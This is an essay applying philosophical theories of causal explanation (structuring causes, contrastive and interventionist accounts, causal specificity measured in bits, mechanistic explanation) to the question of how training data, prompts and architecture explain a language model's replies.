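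Dretske wanted to show how beliefs can explain behaviour even if nerves and muscles account for every bodily movement. He treated behaviour as a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. One can ask what started the process, or why C causes M rather than some other movement. In his main example, a rat in a cage gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, some state of the rat's brain registers the light but has no effect on its paw. The rat presses the lever by chance and gets food, and this state gradually comes to cause pressing. It would not have gained that control if the food hadn't depended on the light. So the past correlation between this state and the light helps explain how the rat's brain is organised now. Lockery and Stich found that this account agreed quite well with what neuroscientists knew about simple learning, but thought it a poor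 model of human thought.

The distinction applies fairly directly to a language model. The prompt is the trigger, the weights correspond to the wiring, and training corresponds to the electrician. Reinforcement learning is also rather like the rat's training, because the reward depends on the model's own output.

The trigger, which is the prompt and any random choice of tokens, explains why the model produced this reply now. The structuring cause explains why this model gives a reply like that to a prompt like this. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about medicines and one of them receives dangerous advice. Training is a poor explanation of why that person received it, since the same training shaped all the other replies. An unusual phrase in the prompt might be a good one. But if everyone who asks about a certain medicine gets the same bad advice, it is useless to say that they got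 it because they asked, and we should look at the training instead.

Dretske's critics objected that he had explained why a type of internal state causes a type of movement, but not what a belief contributes on each occasion. The same objection applies to explaining an AI model's behavior by its training, because training explains a single reply only as an instance of a general tendency.

Prompts can also be structuring causes. Developers often put standing instructions before anything the user types, and a user can begin a conversation by asking for every answer in French. When a later question gets a French answer, the question is the trigger, and the earlier instruction is the reason the answer is in French. The instruction has this effect without changing the weights. Someone who assumes that every structuring cause lies in the training data will overlook it, and changing an instruction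 is far easier than retraining a model.

### Mayr's two kinds of biology

Biologists draw a similar distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, which they owe largely to Ernst Mayr. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire began migrating on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes, which act during the organism's life, were that a cold air mass had arrived that day and that the shortening days had already made the bird physiologically ready to leave. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that their evolutionary history has given them a genetic constitution that responds to such cues. A screech owl next to the warbler would have felt the same cold air but stayed, because it lacks that genetic constitution.

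Mayr thought that biologists need both proximate and ultimate causes, and that many old quarrels came from people offering one as a rival to the other. Many arguments about AI arise the same way, with one person citing the training objective and another citing a circuit. Mayr's distinction differs from Dretske's, though. Mayr counts the warbler's nervous system as a proximate cause, while Dretske treats it as part of how the bird is structured. A model's weights would likewise be a proximate cause in Mayr's sense and part of the model's structure in Dretske's. Only the training that produced them resembles an ultimate cause.

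Later critics argued that the division hides too much. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (2011), by Kevin Laland and colleagues, objects to the view that natural selection shapes organisms from outside while development merely carries out the result. Organisms change the conditions that select them. For example, people who kept dairy cattle created an environment that favoured adults who could digest milk. Development also makes some variations far more likely than others, and selection can act only on variations that occur. A defender of Mayr can reply that "How does it work?" and "How did it come to be?" remain different questions even if their answers depend on each other. That seems right, but the defender then has to accept that nobody can answer the second question without considering how the organism works.

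Both criticisms apply to how people talk about reward. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers determine which rewards it gets, and each round of training changes the answers it will produce in the next. Attributing a habit to "the reward signal" leaves this out and makes reward sound like an outside force acting on a passive model. Reward can also strengthen only the answers a model produces, and those depend on its pretraining, so the same reward could lead two different pretrained models to quite different habits.

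### What selection explains

Another dispute is whether ultimate causes explain anything about an individual. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why any particular child does, which depends on that child's parents, teachers and practice. Sober thought that natural selection similarly explains why a population consists of organisms with a certain trait, but that an individual has the trait because of the genes it inherited and how it developed.

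Karen Neander disagreed in *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988). Her argument is about cumulative selection, in which a trait such as an eye evolves through a long series of small changes over many generations. When selection spreads an early change through a population, many more organisms have that change, and the next one could occur in any of them. Selection therefore affects which new combinations of genes are likely to arise, as well as which ones survive. An admission rule has no such effect on reading, since turning some children away doesn't make anyone a better reader. Neander reasoned that if selection helped to bring an organism's genes together, it is part of the explanation of why that organism has its eyes.

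Sober replied that selection can help to explain how a complex trait first arose without explaining why a given individual has it. Some defenders of his position add that if selection had gone differently among a person's distant ancestors, other people would have been born, rather than the same person with different eyes. Selection would then determine which individuals exist without changing any individual's traits. This argument assumes that nobody could have had different biological origins, which is plausible but open to dispute.

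Dretske agreed with Sober, so he based his account of belief on learning, which changes the individual that learns, rather than on evolution.

### One network, altered step by step

Training a network also changes an individual. The gradient indicates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and each step of training moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient at the old weights

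Training changes a network's weights, but it remains the same network. It existed before the first training step, with random weights, and it would still have existed if the developers had given it other data. The argument about identity therefore doesn't apply, because there is a definite network that would have turned out differently. Training is more like a tutor teaching one child to read than like Sober's classroom. If training produced a network's tendency to say that nonexistent emojis exist, then training explains why that particular network has the tendency.

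Neander's point about accumulation also holds for training. The gradient at any step depends on the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so an early change can make a later one possible. The process is simpler than in biology, where a population has to preserve the early change until the later one occurs.

The comparison with natural selection, which some interpretability researchers draw on, is much weaker in other respects. Natural selection works on differences among organisms that reproduce, and mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. An ordinary training run has one network and no offspring, and the gradient gives a direction of improvement for every weight, so training doesn't have to rely on chance variation. A biological argument that depends on competition within a population or on chance mutations therefore needs a separate defence before anyone applies it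 to a model.

Sober's classroom example does apply to other things developers do, such as training several versions of a model and releasing the one with the best test results. That choice explains why the public got a polite model, but the model is polite because of its own training run. Reinforcement learning combines selection with training, because it favours some of the model's answers over others and then uses the result to alter the network that produced them.

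Training can explain a trait without having rewarded that trait. Sober illustrated the same point about evolution with a toy that sorts balls through a series of holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Similarly, if developers reward a model for correct answers, and the correct answers in its training also tend to be long, the model may learn to write long answers. Its training would explain the habit even though nobody had rewarded length itself. A developer who wanted shorter answers would need to know whether the reward had depended on correctness or length.

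## Which causes make the difference

For a developer who wants a model to give shorter answers, the useful question is why it gives long answers rather than short ones. A full list of what contributed to the long answers is of little use. Philosophers call "why this rather than that?" questions contrastive, and they call the alternative that didn't happen (here, short answers) the foil.

### This rather than that

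Lewis illustrated contrastive questions with a trip he took in 1979. He visited Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. He also liked places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains. This helped cause the trip too, but it would equally have helped cause a trip to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead. Someone who asks a contrastive question wants to know how the actual causal history differs from the one the alternative would have had.

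"It was trained on internet text" usually fails this test. Suppose someone asks why GPT-5 said that a seahorse emoji exists rather than denying it. A denial would have come from the same network, trained on the same text. A narrower claim about the data can pass. If false posts about the emoji contributed to the error, they pass, because they would hardly have caused a correct denial.

Some contrastive questions have no answer. Lewis thought that we can explain a chance event, but not why it happened rather than another outcome of the same chance process, because the two outcomes would have had the same history. Suppose a network gives one wrong symbol a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.3, and the program happens to draw the less likely one. The weights and the prompt explain both probabilities, but they don't explain why the program drew one symbol rather than the other.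 (Programs usually get their "random" numbers from a fixed procedure, so strictly there is a difference to cite, but it is only a different number.)

Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that Lewis's test is too easy to pass. Suppose Oxford had also sent an invitation. The Monash invitation would no longer explain why the trip was to Monash rather than Oxford, but it would still pass the test, because it was a cause of the trip to Monash and would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. The test also fails when both outcomes could have happened together. Suppose Smith and Jones both have syphilis, but only Smith develops paresis, a late complication of the disease. Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis, because Jones had syphilis too. Yet it passes Lewis's test, because it was a cause of Smith's paresis and would not have caused paresis in Jones.

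Lipton proposes instead that we cite a cause of what happened that had no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, Monash but not Oxford invited Lewis, and Smith but not Jones had syphilis. This works like a controlled experiment, in which researchers look for the one relevant difference between two similar cases. A cause may then explain one contrast and not another. High altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race, if Johnson runs well in thin air and Christie doesn't. But if Williams copes with thin air just as well, the altitude won't explain why Johnson beat Williams.

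An architectural fact can likewise explain some differences in behavior but not others. The transformer design can't explain why a model answered a question wrongly on Monday and correctly on Tuesday, since the design was the same on both days. But suppose two models learned from the same text, and only one can recall a name from the start of a long document. If that model has attention and the other doesn't, this difference in design is a good candidate for the cause.

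A well-chosen foil can also distinguish between rival explanations of an error. Vogel, for example, gives two explanations of the seahorse error, false posts and extrapolation from other sea creatures. Suppose a model correctly denied that some other sea creature had an emoji. Extrapolation would apply equally to both animals, so it couldn't by itself explain why the model was wrong only about the seahorse. False posts could, if people had written them only about the seahorse.

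Lipton admits that the condition needs more work. It doesn't define which absences count as corresponding. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, for example, but that doesn't explain why he didn't go to Oxford. The condition also doesn't cover contrasts that involve only one actual case, such as why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. And two real cases nearly always differ in several ways, some of which may have opposing effects. Two companies' models, for instance, differ in their data, size, tokeniser and post-training, so comparing them rarely isolates one cause.

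Stating the contrast still helps, because it directs attention to causes that someone could usefully change. Lipton imagines a car belching thick black smoke, and a complete derivation of the smoke from laws and conditions. Many of the causes in the derivation also cause the engine to run normally, so removing one might only stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* is much more helpful. Similarly, web text is a cause of both a chatbot's errors and its ability to write sentences.

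### Changing one thing

Lipton notes that ideally we would compare a case with itself. The best comparison for Smith would be a Smith who never developed paresis, but no such person exists, so we look at Jones. James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation is about comparisons of this ideal kind.

An intervention on a factor sets its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and affects the outcome only through that factor. It must also be unrelated to the outcome's other causes. A barometer shows why these conditions matter. Its needle drops before a storm, so the needle predicts the weather. But someone who pushes the needle down doesn't bring on a storm, because the push breaks the link between the needle and the air pressure. Written with the usual "do" notation,

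P(storm | needle is low) is high, but P(storm | do(needle is low)) = P(storm)

In the causal models that Harding and colleagues use, each variable's value is a function of the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and leaving the other functions unchanged.

It is hard to intervene this cleanly on training data. A developer who deletes every forum post to remove false claims about emojis also deletes jokes, slang and many answered questions. If the model's error then disappears, the developer knows that something in the forums mattered, but not whether the false claims did. Replacing only the false claims with neutral text of the same length would come closer to isolating their effect.

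Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, as quoted by Harding and colleagues, hold that explaining a phenomenon means providing the resources to answer "a variety of what-if-things-had-been-different questions". This requirement excludes irrelevant facts that can look explanatory. In an example from Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. One can infer the outcome from the fact that nobody who takes the pills as directed is likely to become pregnant, but the pills do not explain it, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Similarly, a claim that some group of documents made a model polite fails if the model would have been just as polite without them.

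Woodward doesn't require an explanation to describe the mechanism. Someone who knows how far a spring stretches under each weight can explain why it is twelve centimetres long rather than ten by citing the heavier weight. They can also say how long it would be under a different weight, without knowing anything about the atoms in the steel. Similarly, a developer might learn how often a model makes an error when trained on data with different proportions of false posts, without looking inside the network. Woodward would say that the developer already has an explanation, though philosophers who require a mechanism would call it incomplete.

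Harding and colleagues report that, in Woodward's account, once context has set the contrast in the question, the quality of the explanation doesn't depend on who hears it. They disagree, since their own measure of quality depends on what the listener has to decide.

### Stability and specificity

Many factors meet Woodward's basic condition. A chatbot's reply would have been different if the power had failed, if the developers had never trained the network, or if a technician had set half of its weights to zero. Woodward therefore also grades causal dependence by other features, including stability and specificity.

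Stability is how far the dependence persists when background conditions change. Unstable effects are common in work on language models. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which edits changed a model's answer to a question but stopped working when the question was reworded. Someone told only that an edit had "changed what the model knows" would expect it to work for the reworded question too. The effects of training data can also be unstable. A set of documents might produce a habit in a small model but not in a large one, or only when the documents appear late in training.

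Specificity is how finely changes in the cause map onto changes in the effect. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* contrasts an on/off switch with the dial of a refrigerator thermostat. The dial has six settings, each with its own temperature, such as 2.5°C for setting 2 and 5°C for setting 3. Someone who knows about the dial can answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise, and has more control over the temperature, than someone who knows only about the switch.

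Many remarks about training are too general. "It says that because it was trained" only distinguishes a trained network, which produces sentences, from an untrained one, which produces noise. A developer can also vary how the network is trained, for example by changing the proportion of legal documents, the order of the material or the reward for a short answer, and the model will change accordingly. Someone who cites the proportion of legal documents is still citing part of the training, but gives an engineer much more to work with.

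Biologists distinguish causes that instruct from causes that merely permit. A protein is a permissive cause when it sets off the development of an entire body part without determining the details of its form. Electric power is likewise a permissive cause of a chatbot's reply, while the prompt is an instructive one. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, explores Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify this contrast. If it can, we can also use it to describe some enabling conditions without relying on what people consider normal.

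Stability and specificity can conflict. Every reply depends on electric power, whatever the model or prompt, so this dependence is extremely stable, but power is a very unspecific cause. The exact wording of a prompt may be a highly specific cause, but its influence may vanish when the company updates the model. Which property matters more depends on whether someone wants to fix one system now or learn something that will apply to the next one.

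### What varied among the flies

John Stuart Mill doubted that anything except our interests could justify singling out some causes and treating the rest as background. Geneticists do this when they credit genes with traits such as eye colour, although much else in the cell is just as necessary. Critics call this a bias. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) responds to Mill by arguing that the choice can reflect a real difference among the causes.

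He proposes looking at what varied in an actual population. *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (Northcott 2009) describes his central example, from classical experiments on fruit flies. Many factors could have changed the flies' eye colour, and these are potential difference-makers. Among the laboratory flies, only one of these factors varied, a particular gene. Its variation fully accounted for the differences in eye colour, so the gene was the actual difference-maker.

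The prompts and the random draws are the actual difference-makers among the replies that one chatbot gives in a day. When different companies' chatbots all answer the same question, the training data is an actual difference-maker and the prompt is not.

Northcott accepts that once someone has chosen a population, the facts settle which factor is the actual difference-maker. But Northcott objects that choosing the population also restricts which causes can qualify, in addition to specifying the effect, and that people make this choice for their own reasons. For example, eye colour also depends on whether a certain protein is available later in the fly's development. The experimental flies all had the protein, so only the gene qualified, but the result would have been different in flies that differed in the protein. The objection seems right, and it leaves Waters's view close to that of Mackie,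 who had treated causes as relative to a field of comparison forty years earlier. Waters's proposal is still useful in practice because, under it, anyone who says "the data made the difference" has to name the cases being compared.

Researchers may also care about variation they create themselves. Transfer RNA, a molecule that helps cells build proteins, could in principle have a fine-grained influence on a protein's sequence, but biologists long treated it as a mere intermediary because they saw no such influence in nature. Then Peter Schultz's laboratory engineered new forms of it. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* uses this case to argue that explanations in biology shouldn't be limited to natural or previously existing variation. Interpretability research also depends on artificial variation. Disabling an attention head may be the best way to find out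 what it does, even though no user talks to a chatbot in that condition. Waters can accommodate such experiments because he allows laboratory populations to count, but the experiments don't show that the head accounts for any difference between the replies users actually receive.

### Specificity in bits

Specificity is a matter of degree, so it would help to have a number for it. Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, take one from information theory. Their measure uses entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome. It is 0 bits if the outcome is certain and 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is the amount by which setting C reduces the uncertainty about E, on average:

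I = H(E) − H(E | do(C))

Here H(E) is the entropy of the effect when C is varied by intervention. H(E | do(C)) is the average entropy of the effect when C is set to each of its values, weighted by the probability of that value. If all six settings of the refrigerator dial are equally likely and each always gives a different temperature, the dial scores log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A perfectly reliable on/off switch scores 1 bit if both positions are equally likely.

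An invented example shows how the measure applies to a language model. A developer trains two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether their training text contained slang. Each version handles half of the conversations, and half of the prompts it receives are casual and half are formal. The version that learned from slang uses it in 80% of its replies to casual prompts, and the other version uses it in 20%. Neither ever uses slang in reply to a formal prompt.

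The four combinations of version and prompt are equally common, so the overall probability of a slang reply is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25. For an outcome that either happens, with probability *p*, or doesn't, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which gives H(0.25) = 0.811 bits. This is the uncertainty about a reply before anyone sets the data or the prompt.

We score the training data by setting it to each of its two values while the prompts vary as before. With slang in the data, the probability of a slang reply is (0.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4, and the entropy is 0.971. Without slang in the data, the probability is (0.2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.1, and the entropy is 0.469. The two entropies average 0.720, so the data carries 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits.

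The same calculation works for the style of the prompt. With casual prompts, the probability of slang is (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit. With formal prompts, slang never occurs, so the entropy is 0. The average entropy is 0.5 bits, so prompt style provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about whether slang occurs, more than three times as much as the data.

Both versions have the same architecture, so setting it to that one value leaves the uncertainty at 0.811 bits. The architecture therefore provides no information.

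Suppose next that the developer looks only at casual prompts. The overall probability of slang is then 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit. The probability is 0.8 with slang in the data and 0.2 without it. The entropy is 0.722 bits in both cases, so the data now carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The data's score has tripled, although neither version of the chatbot has changed.

Other choices also change the scores. Suppose the developer again includes both kinds of prompt, but 99% of the conversations go to the version that learned from slang, which might be realistic for models trained on web text. Or suppose each version also exists with a second architecture that never produces slang, and the two architectures are equally common.

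| What varies (all figures invented) | Training data | Prompt style | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and prompts, half and half | 0.09 bits | 0.31 bits | 0 bits |
| Data only, with every prompt casual | 0.28 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Data and prompts, with slang in the data 99% of the time | 0.003 bits | 0.60 bits | 0 bits |
| Data, prompts and architecture, half and half | 0.04 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits |

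A cause can therefore score low even when the effect depends heavily on it. In the third row, removing the slang from the data would cut slang replies to casual prompts from 80% to 20%, but the data scores almost nothing because it almost never varies. The architecture scores nothing in the first three rows for the same reason, although there would be no replies without it.

The scores can't serve as shares of responsibility either. In the original set-up, setting both the data and the prompt reduces the uncertainty by about 0.45 bits, but their separate scores add up to only 0.40. The remaining 0.05 comes from the combination, because the data matters only when the prompt is casual. The measure has no rule for dividing this amount between the data and the prompt.

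Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its values. The question of how much the training data matters therefore has no numerical answer until someone chooses a distribution, after which the answer is a matter of fact. Someone who wants to know why users' experiences differ should use the prompts and models that users actually encounter, while an engineer should use the changes that the company could realistically make. But a company that wanted its data to look unimportant could do so while publishing only correct figures, by including a large number of formal prompts.

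Biologists have had a dispute of this kind over what determines the sequence of a protein. Marcel Weber argued that genes have the most fine-grained influence on it. Griffiths and colleagues replied that the factors that cut and rejoin a gene's RNA message can have even finer-grained influence. According to *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, they ranked the causes differently because Weber counted variation that is biologically normal, while Griffiths and colleagues counted variation that actually occurs. More careful calculation can't settle which kind of variation should count.

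The measure also captures only part of what people mean by specificity. In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat distinguishes at least two concepts of specificity and argues that information measures have mostly dealt with one. Suppose a dial has a hundred equally likely settings, and fifty turn a lamp on while fifty turn it off. The dial scores 1 bit, the same as an ordinary switch, although its settings don't correspond one-to-one with the lamp's states. Bourrat proposes a separate measure for one-to-one correspondence. The difference could matter to a developer, because a thousand different training sets might all produce the same habit. The habit would then be poor evidence of which set the model had learned from.

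### Matching the claim to the evidence

In the slang example, the effect of each intervention was assumed. In practice, researchers have to find it out, and they often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internals should match the kind of evidence behind it. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, whose rungs are observation, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

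In their refusal example, a researcher who can only predict refusals from a layer's activations shouldn't write that the layer computes refusal. Even if changing those activations changes the refusal rate, that doesn't establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would persist under a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). Counterfactual claims about what would have changed the reply to one specific prompt need even stronger evidence.

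Averages for the two chatbots don't establish what caused a single reply. Given 100 casual prompts, the version trained on slang answers 80 in slang, and the other version answers 20 in slang. At most 20 of the first version's 80 slang replies would have been in slang anyway, so at least 60 depended on the data. All 80 could have depended on it, if the other version used slang only for the prompts that the first answered formally. A user who gets one of the 80 replies can infer that it probably depended on the data, but can't be sure from the averages alone.

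Evidence that components are sufficient to change a behaviour also does not establish that they are necessary for it. If patching some components into a network changes its behaviour, those components are enough, on average, to shift the output. Joshi and colleagues point out that other components might do the same, and that the original behaviour might survive without the ones the researcher found. A phrase such as "the circuit for refusal" implies that there is only one. Researchers can partly address this problem by testing whether removing the components abolishes the behaviour, as well as whether inserting them produces it.

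One study compared the strength of wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Most of these were one rung too high, but 23 were two rungs too high, as when a paper reports that a model "encodes" something based on correlation alone. Such mismatches were more common in papers about circuits than in applied work.

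These figures are rough. Language models did the labelling, and seven of them agreed only moderately about how strong the wording was. Claude Opus 4.5 found a mismatch in 53.5% of claims in the main analysis, but in 41.9% when the researchers reran it with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues also warn against taking the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Words like "encodes" may be a convention that specialists know how to discount, but outsiders may not know to do this, and many of them will read a company's statement that it has found "the feature responsible" for a harmful reply.

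Some interpretability researchers think a method should be judged by its success on useful, measurable tasks, regardless of the causal terms used to describe it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They cite tools that read information from a model's activations accurately in testing but fail on different kinds of text. The reply is strong where safety is at stake, because a developer needs to know when a method will stop working. It is weaker for exploratory research, where they accept that a method that merely works may be enough.

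A researcher can run a network again on the same prompt, with the same random numbers and one altered activation, and see whether the reply changes. For a claim about the activation itself, this is about as close as possible to Lipton's ideal of comparing a case with itself, which medicine can't do because no patient can go through the same illness twice. A claim about a concept such as honesty is harder to check, because the researcher must also show that the alteration changed the model's representation of honesty and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues are cautious about counterfactuals and leave open when patching a transformer answers a counterfactual question about a concept.

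## Whether an explanation must give the mechanism

A researcher who alters one activation and sees the reply change has found something that affects the reply, but may not know how it does so. Woodward would still call the finding explanatory, just as he would say that a heavier weight explains why a spring is longer. Other philosophers think that explaining something means showing how it works. By their standard, most remarks about training data explain very little, because they describe none of the huge number of steps between a document and a reply.

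### Following the process

Wesley Salmon approached this view by asking whether explanations would give any new knowledge to a being that knew all the laws of nature and the state of the whole world at one moment, and could calculate everything else. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, he came to think this was a clumsy way to put the question, because such a being would never be puzzled enough to ask why. But he kept the main idea of his answer, that explanatory knowledge is knowledge of the mechanisms that produce what we observe.

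Salmon called this the ontic conception of explanation, and contrasted it with Hempel's idea that an explanation gives us grounds to expect an event. A falling barometer gives us grounds to expect a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm. Railton agreed that explanations reveal the mechanisms that produce things, although he was more willing than Salmon to accept explanations that aren't causal.

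Salmon proposed recognising a causal process by its ability to transmit a mark. In a well-known illustration, a rotating lamp in the middle of a round room throws a spot of light that travels around the wall. If someone holds red glass in the beam near the lamp, the light is red all the way to the wall. If they stick red film to one patch of the wall, the spot turns red only while it crosses that patch. Salmon called the moving spot a pseudo-process because, unlike the beam, it doesn't transmit marks.

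On Salmon's view, a causal process can transmit a mark, meaning that a change made at one point persists at later points. Interpretability researchers run a similar test when they alter an activation in an early layer and check whether the alteration survives into later ones. A chatbot's replies to a thousand separate users are more like Salmon's example of a spot of light moving across a wall, because editing one reply leaves the others unchanged. Training can also transmit marks, since every later step starts from weights that a document has changed. So Salmon's view doesn't rule out explaining a reply by the training data, but the explanation has to trace the process from the data to the reply.

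Salmon admitted with regret that he could not keep counterfactual claims out of the test. To say that a process transmits a mark, one has to say what would have happened without the mark. He had wanted an entirely empirical account of causation, but he ended up relying on the kind of dependence that Lewis and Woodward start from.

### Parts, activities and missing arrows

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, found Salmon's account of processes and marks too limited for biology. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and diffusing and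 binding are activities. Both matter because an entity causes something only by doing something, so strictly speaking it is penicillin's activity that clears up pneumonia.

A diagram of a mechanism might show A → B → C. Each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can say which one, the explanation has a gap. Machamer and colleagues limit their argument to neurobiology and molecular biology, and don't claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. Philosophers who took up this approach have mostly avoided strict definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. They also disagree about what causation is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists mark transmission, activities and counterfactual dependence among their answers.

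Carl Craver later graded descriptions of mechanisms on two scales, most fully in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). The first is completeness, which runs from a mechanism sketch, with some parts or steps left blank, to an ideally complete description of everything relevant. Sketches often cover their blanks with what Craver calls filler terms, such as "activate", "encode" and "represent", which indicate that something happens without specifying what. The second scale runs from how a thing could possibly work to how it actually does. A description can rank high on either scale and low on the other, so one with every step filled in may still be false.

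One of Craver's main examples is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Their equations accurately reproduced the spike in voltage. One can read a term in them as meaning that four particles must all move into position before potassium can cross the membrane, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that quite different equations would have fitted the data equally well. In Craver's view, the model described how a cell might produce the spike, and later work on ion channels established how cells actually do it.

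On this view, a claim about training data is at best a sketch. "The model picked it up from the web" links forum posts to a reply, but "picked it up" is a filler term for the steps between them. Huang's account of the seahorse error gives more steps, but it only describes how the error could happen. To confirm it, someone would have to find the combined "seahorse" and "emoji" state in the activations and change the symbol by changing that state. Craver counts the history that brought something about as one kind of mechanistic explanation, alongside a description of its working parts, so he would object to the missing steps rather than to the appeal to the past.

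Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a case where the missing steps matter. CLIP is an image model that learned to match pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Methods that highlight which parts of a picture influenced the output would correctly point to the label, but they wouldn't explain why the model went by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then looked inside CLIP and found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain.

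The training objective makes this finding unsurprising in hindsight, since words inside a picture often match the words beside it. But a network could also meet that objective by reading labels and recognising objects separately, and giving the object priority when they conflict. Someone who knew only the objective couldn't tell whether CLIP did this.

### How much detail to leave out

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that more detail does not always make an explanation better, even if gaps are a fault. The paper compares four descriptions of how a nerve cell releases signalling molecules after exposure to them. The first, the textbook description, traces the signal through channels in the cell's membrane, which open one after another and let charged particles in. In the second, exposure always makes the membrane vibrate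 slightly and calcium always enters the cell later, although the vibration contributes nothing. The third divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next, and the fourth follows every atom.

All four descriptions show organised parts that change in regular ways and lead from input to output, yet only the textbook description is a good explanation. Mechanists reject the others by requiring real causes, natural parts and the right level of detail. Franklin-Hall argues that they have not explained these requirements well enough to rule the others out, and that without them the theory amounts to little more than the slogan "some explanations show how things work".

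It is easy to describe a language model too coarsely or in too much detail to explain its behavior. Someone could divide a forty-layer network into four blocks of ten and correctly report that each block passes its results to the next. They could also list every multiplication the network performs. Neither description would help someone who wants to know why the model says that a nonexistent emoji exists.

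In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposes a rule for deciding which details an explanation can omit. We start with a causal account that guarantees the event, then remove each detail, or make it vaguer, as long as what remains still guarantees the event. The details left are the ones that made a difference. If a ten-kilogram cannonball breaks a window, we replace the exact weight with a range of weights and omit the gravitational pull of distant planets. Applied to a network, the rule would discard the later decimal places of most weights, because the reply would be the same without them.

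Strevens's rule lets an explanation make a detail vaguer, but not hide a step inside a black box, which states only that some mechanism leads from input to output. Scientists often use black boxes, and Strevens accepts that they have their place, but he considers an explanation that contains one shallow. To deepen it, someone has to show how the cause leads to the effect. Strevens agrees with Franklin-Hall that an explanation can contain too much, and with Craver that it shouldn't leave out the mechanism. By Strevens's standard, a well-tested claim that false posts cause a certain error is a true but shallow explanation.

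### The cracked flask

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended explanations that leave out the mechanism in *Program Explanation* (1990) and *In Defence of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992). In one of their examples, the water in a closed flask reaches boiling point and the glass cracks. A particular molecule or group of molecules struck the glass hard enough to break a bond at a particular place. We could explain the crack by describing that collision, but people usually explain it by the temperature of the water.

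Jackson and Pettit accept that the molecules produced the crack. The temperature made it nearly certain that some molecule or other would break a bond, so they say that it "programmed" for the crack. A computer program similarly ensures that certain things will happen, although the machine's electronics produce them.

Some invented numbers show what the temperature adds. Suppose that a thousand molecules in the boiling water get a chance to break a weak bond, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The probability that at least one succeeds is

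1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

Without the molecule that broke the bond, the probability that one of the other 999 would have broken it is still about 99.996%. If the water had been cool, and each molecule had had only one chance in a million, the probability would have been about 0.1%. We can learn what happened in this flask from a description of the collision, but we also need the temperature to know that the flask would almost certainly have cracked without that collision.

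The argument has been extended to causes that are distant in time. We can know the last links of a causal chain without knowing whether the earlier cause would have led to the same result by another route. Suppose two networks learn from the same text but start from different random weights, and end up with different circuits and the same bad habit. Each circuit explains how its network produces the habit, but only the shared text explains why a network would have acquired it from either set of starting weights.

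This defence helps a claim about training data only if the habit is likely in networks trained on such data. For example, "It was trained on internet text" explains why a model can write grammatical English, since practically any large network trained on enough English web text can. It doesn't explain a habit that only a few such networks have.

A mechanist can reply that the temperature is a good explanation only because physicists know that molecules move faster in hotter water. That is general knowledge of a mechanism, and without it the temperature might be no better an explanation than the barometer. The mechanist is right that we need some reason to think the temperature is a cause, but an experiment could supply one. Someone who had never heard of molecules could heat some closed flasks, leave similar ones cold, and learn that heating cracks them.

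### Where to stop

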